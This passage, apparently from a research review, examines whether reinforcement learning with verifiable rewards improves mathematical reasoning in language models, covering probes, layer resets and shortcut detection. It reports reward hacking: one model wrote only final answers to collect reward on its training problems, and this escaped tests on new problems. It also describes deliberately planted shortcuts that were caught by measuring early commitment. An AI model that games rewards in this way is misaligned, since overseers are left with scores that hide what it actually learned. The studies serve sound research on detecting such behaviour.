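| After 600 steps | 53.3% | 17.5% | 30.8% |

Adding the features reproduced the effect of training, which was mostly on format. Re-scoring measures the same format gain in a different way. The result may be partly due to where the researchers looked, since features close to the output are likely to concern what the model writes next. They did measure earlier layers, where the largest change was about a fifth as big.

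After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, 98.3 per cent of answers were in the required format, and lenient accuracy was 40.8 per cent, compared with 30.0 per cent for the starting model. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Their percentages and margins of error suggest a test of about 120 problems, so the gain is about 13 more correct answers, which is fairly thin evidence.

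They then tested whether the starting model could already solve the problems that it appeared to learn through training. Using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token but got right after reinforcement learning. They sampled 64 answers to each problem from the starting model, which solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate was 23.5 per cent on a single attempt and 78 per cent when at least one of eight attempts had to be correct (pass@8).

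This is clear evidence of sharpening on these problems, but the problems were easy for a mathematics model. The test resembles the one by Kim and colleagues, where the base model could already solve almost every question, so training could add few new ones. Like other pass@k tests, this one also doesn't measure how the model reached its answers.

Some of the paper's other results fit less well with the idea that training only brings out existing abilities. A few worked examples in the prompt raised a starting model's GSM8K score from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, almost the 76.0 per cent it reached after reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised the score only from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, compared with 61.4 per cent after reinforcement learning.

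Du and colleagues also identified a small set of features linked to arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Adding the arithmetic features to the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained in training. The trained model's arithmetic therefore relies partly on these features, but switching them on in the starting model is not enough to reproduce the gain. The features stayed active in the trained model as it generated text, but faded in the starting model.

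One heavily trained model learned to take a shortcut on its training problems by writing only the final answer, which still earned a high reward. Its responses to those problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9. On GSM8K and MATH-500 it wrote solutions of normal length, so a test on new problems would have missed the shortcut.

### Signs of an error in the reasoning

If RLVR improves reasoning, a trained model might represent its own mistakes more clearly. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested this on 13 versions of the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-1B, saved every 200 steps during RLVR. They took the model's correct solutions to GSM8K problems, planted an error in an early step, for example by adding 3 to a number, and had the model continue from the error. They then trained probes to distinguish the activations in the corrupted solutions from those in the original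 ones.

The AUC for the added 3 stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout training, a variation within the margin of error. Results for two other kinds of error were similarly flat. In a control test, the same kind of probe could tell early versions of the model from late ones at the final answer, with an AUC of 0.93, which shows that the method can detect a change caused by training. The probe was close to chance in the reasoning steps.

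However, the design has a serious gap at the beginning, because the first saved version had already been through 200 steps of RLVR. In the study by Du and colleagues, most of the growth in features was over by step 50, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had settled into writing code within 15 steps under most spurious rewards. Bangera and Gupta could have missed a similarly early change. Their results describe the later part of training, when accuracy rose only from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent.

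Over the same period, pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, or by about three of the 128 problems in this test. This is the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. Bangera and Gupta take the high starting figure as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but that figure also comes from a model 200 steps into training.

The flat probe results are compatible with the finding by Wen and colleagues that the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose throughout training, because a model can make fewer mistakes without representing each mistake more clearly. The probe also cannot show whether the model uses the error signal. Counting how often each version corrects the planted error would be a more direct test.

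### Layers that trigger recall

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* uses internal measurements to study how random or wrong rewards raise the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comparing the pretrained model with a version trained on such rewards. As training went on, the correct answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to the model, while the full text of problem and answer became less predictable. In Llama and OLMo models, both became less predictable. The Qwen pattern is what one would expect if training had strengthened a link from the problem to a stored answer while weakening the model's general command of language somewhat.

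They then looked for where in the network this link lies. They treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Copying the activations of feed-forward blocks from the trained model into the original one restored far more of the trained model's accuracy than copying those of attention components. Earlier research associates feed-forward blocks with stored facts. The effect was strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They concluded from this and other measurements that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and that later layers adapt to it.

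Resetting the weights is the most direct test of this, because it undoes part of the training. The table shows accuracy on the problems the researchers treated as leaked.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78% | 50% |
| After training with spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |

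Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva, so the changes in these layers contributed to the gain. They could not produce it alone, because when the researchers kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, accuracy on Minerva was 46 per cent, below the original model's 50. The percentages are all even numbers, which suggests that each test had 50 problems. If so, the results of resetting layers 18 to 20 and layers 21 to 22 would differ by only three problems on each benchmark.

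The first row shows a weakness in the label "leaked". The original model solved 78 per cent of the MATH-500 problems in this test, although the researchers had chosen them because it got them wrong. It may solve many of them on some attempts but not others. Improvement after training is not evidence of memorisation, since a model that had learned to reason better would also turn wrong answers into right ones.

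The difficulty is greater for Minerva, where Wu and colleagues found almost no contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* nevertheless counts Minerva as contaminated, and the reset lowered the score by more points on Minerva than on MATH-500. The layers may therefore contain something besides recalled answers, such as a habit of writing code or of finishing in the expected format.

After the resets, accuracy on the LiveMathBench problems that had improved stayed at 70 per cent. LiveMathBench is a set of recent problems, so this supports the claim that the effect is specific to older tests. The effect was much larger in a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, where resetting layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy from 39.5 to 2.6 per cent on 38 MATH-500 problems that had improved.

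The researchers also scaled the activity of ten neurons in a layer up or down. At layer 18, this raised accuracy by 4.4 points or lowered it by 3.8. This is weak evidence for recall because the method favours neurons that promote the tokens of the correct answer, so scaling them up partly gives the model the answer. In a sweep across the whole network, accuracy ranged from 32.5 to 57.5 per cent, and scaling neurons in several layers with no role in the explanation changed accuracy as much as it did at layer 18.

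In a more careful version, the researchers halve the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 only when a probe at that layer classifies a problem as leaked. Of 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, the probe flagged 79, and the model failed 19 of the 128 after the intervention. This test ties about 15 per cent of the new successes to the suspected mechanism. The rest could come from recall that relies on other parts of the network or from something other than recall.

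Accuracy on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench did not change, but the probe never triggered on either, so the intervention never took place. The unchanged accuracy is therefore not evidence that the neurons are irrelevant to solving these newer problems.

### Committing to an answer early

This kind of measurement is more convincing if the researcher already knows which answers came from a shortcut. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) arranged this by creating the shortcuts themselves. In one GRPO run, they disguised the correct answer to each mathematics problem as the question's index number. In another, the verifier also accepted any answer divisible by 5. The model from the first run earned high rewards but failed when the researchers removed the index number or made it misleading.

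They called an answer a shortcut if it passed with the hint or the faulty verifier and failed without it. Because this label comes from changing the cue, it is much stronger than one based on improvement after training. They then cut each written solution at several points and measured how strongly the model already favoured one final answer. In shortcut answers, the model usually settled on an answer early and the remaining text justified it, but in ordinary answers its certainty grew as the reasoning went on.

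For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, this measure separated shortcut answers from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.87 for the disguised answers and at least 0.90 for the faulty verifier. On code questions, both AUCs were about 0.77. GPT-4o, which read only the written reasoning, did much worse on the mathematics problems. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed shortcuts and false alarms, was about 0.6, compared with 0.9 for the measure of early commitment.

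A model may also settle quickly on an easy problem that it can solve properly, so early certainty is not always a sign of a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues reduced the risk of confusing the two by using only difficult mathematics problems. The shortcuts they tested were also strong and artificial, since the index number was always the right answer. A pretrained habit that works only some of the time might produce a much weaker signal.
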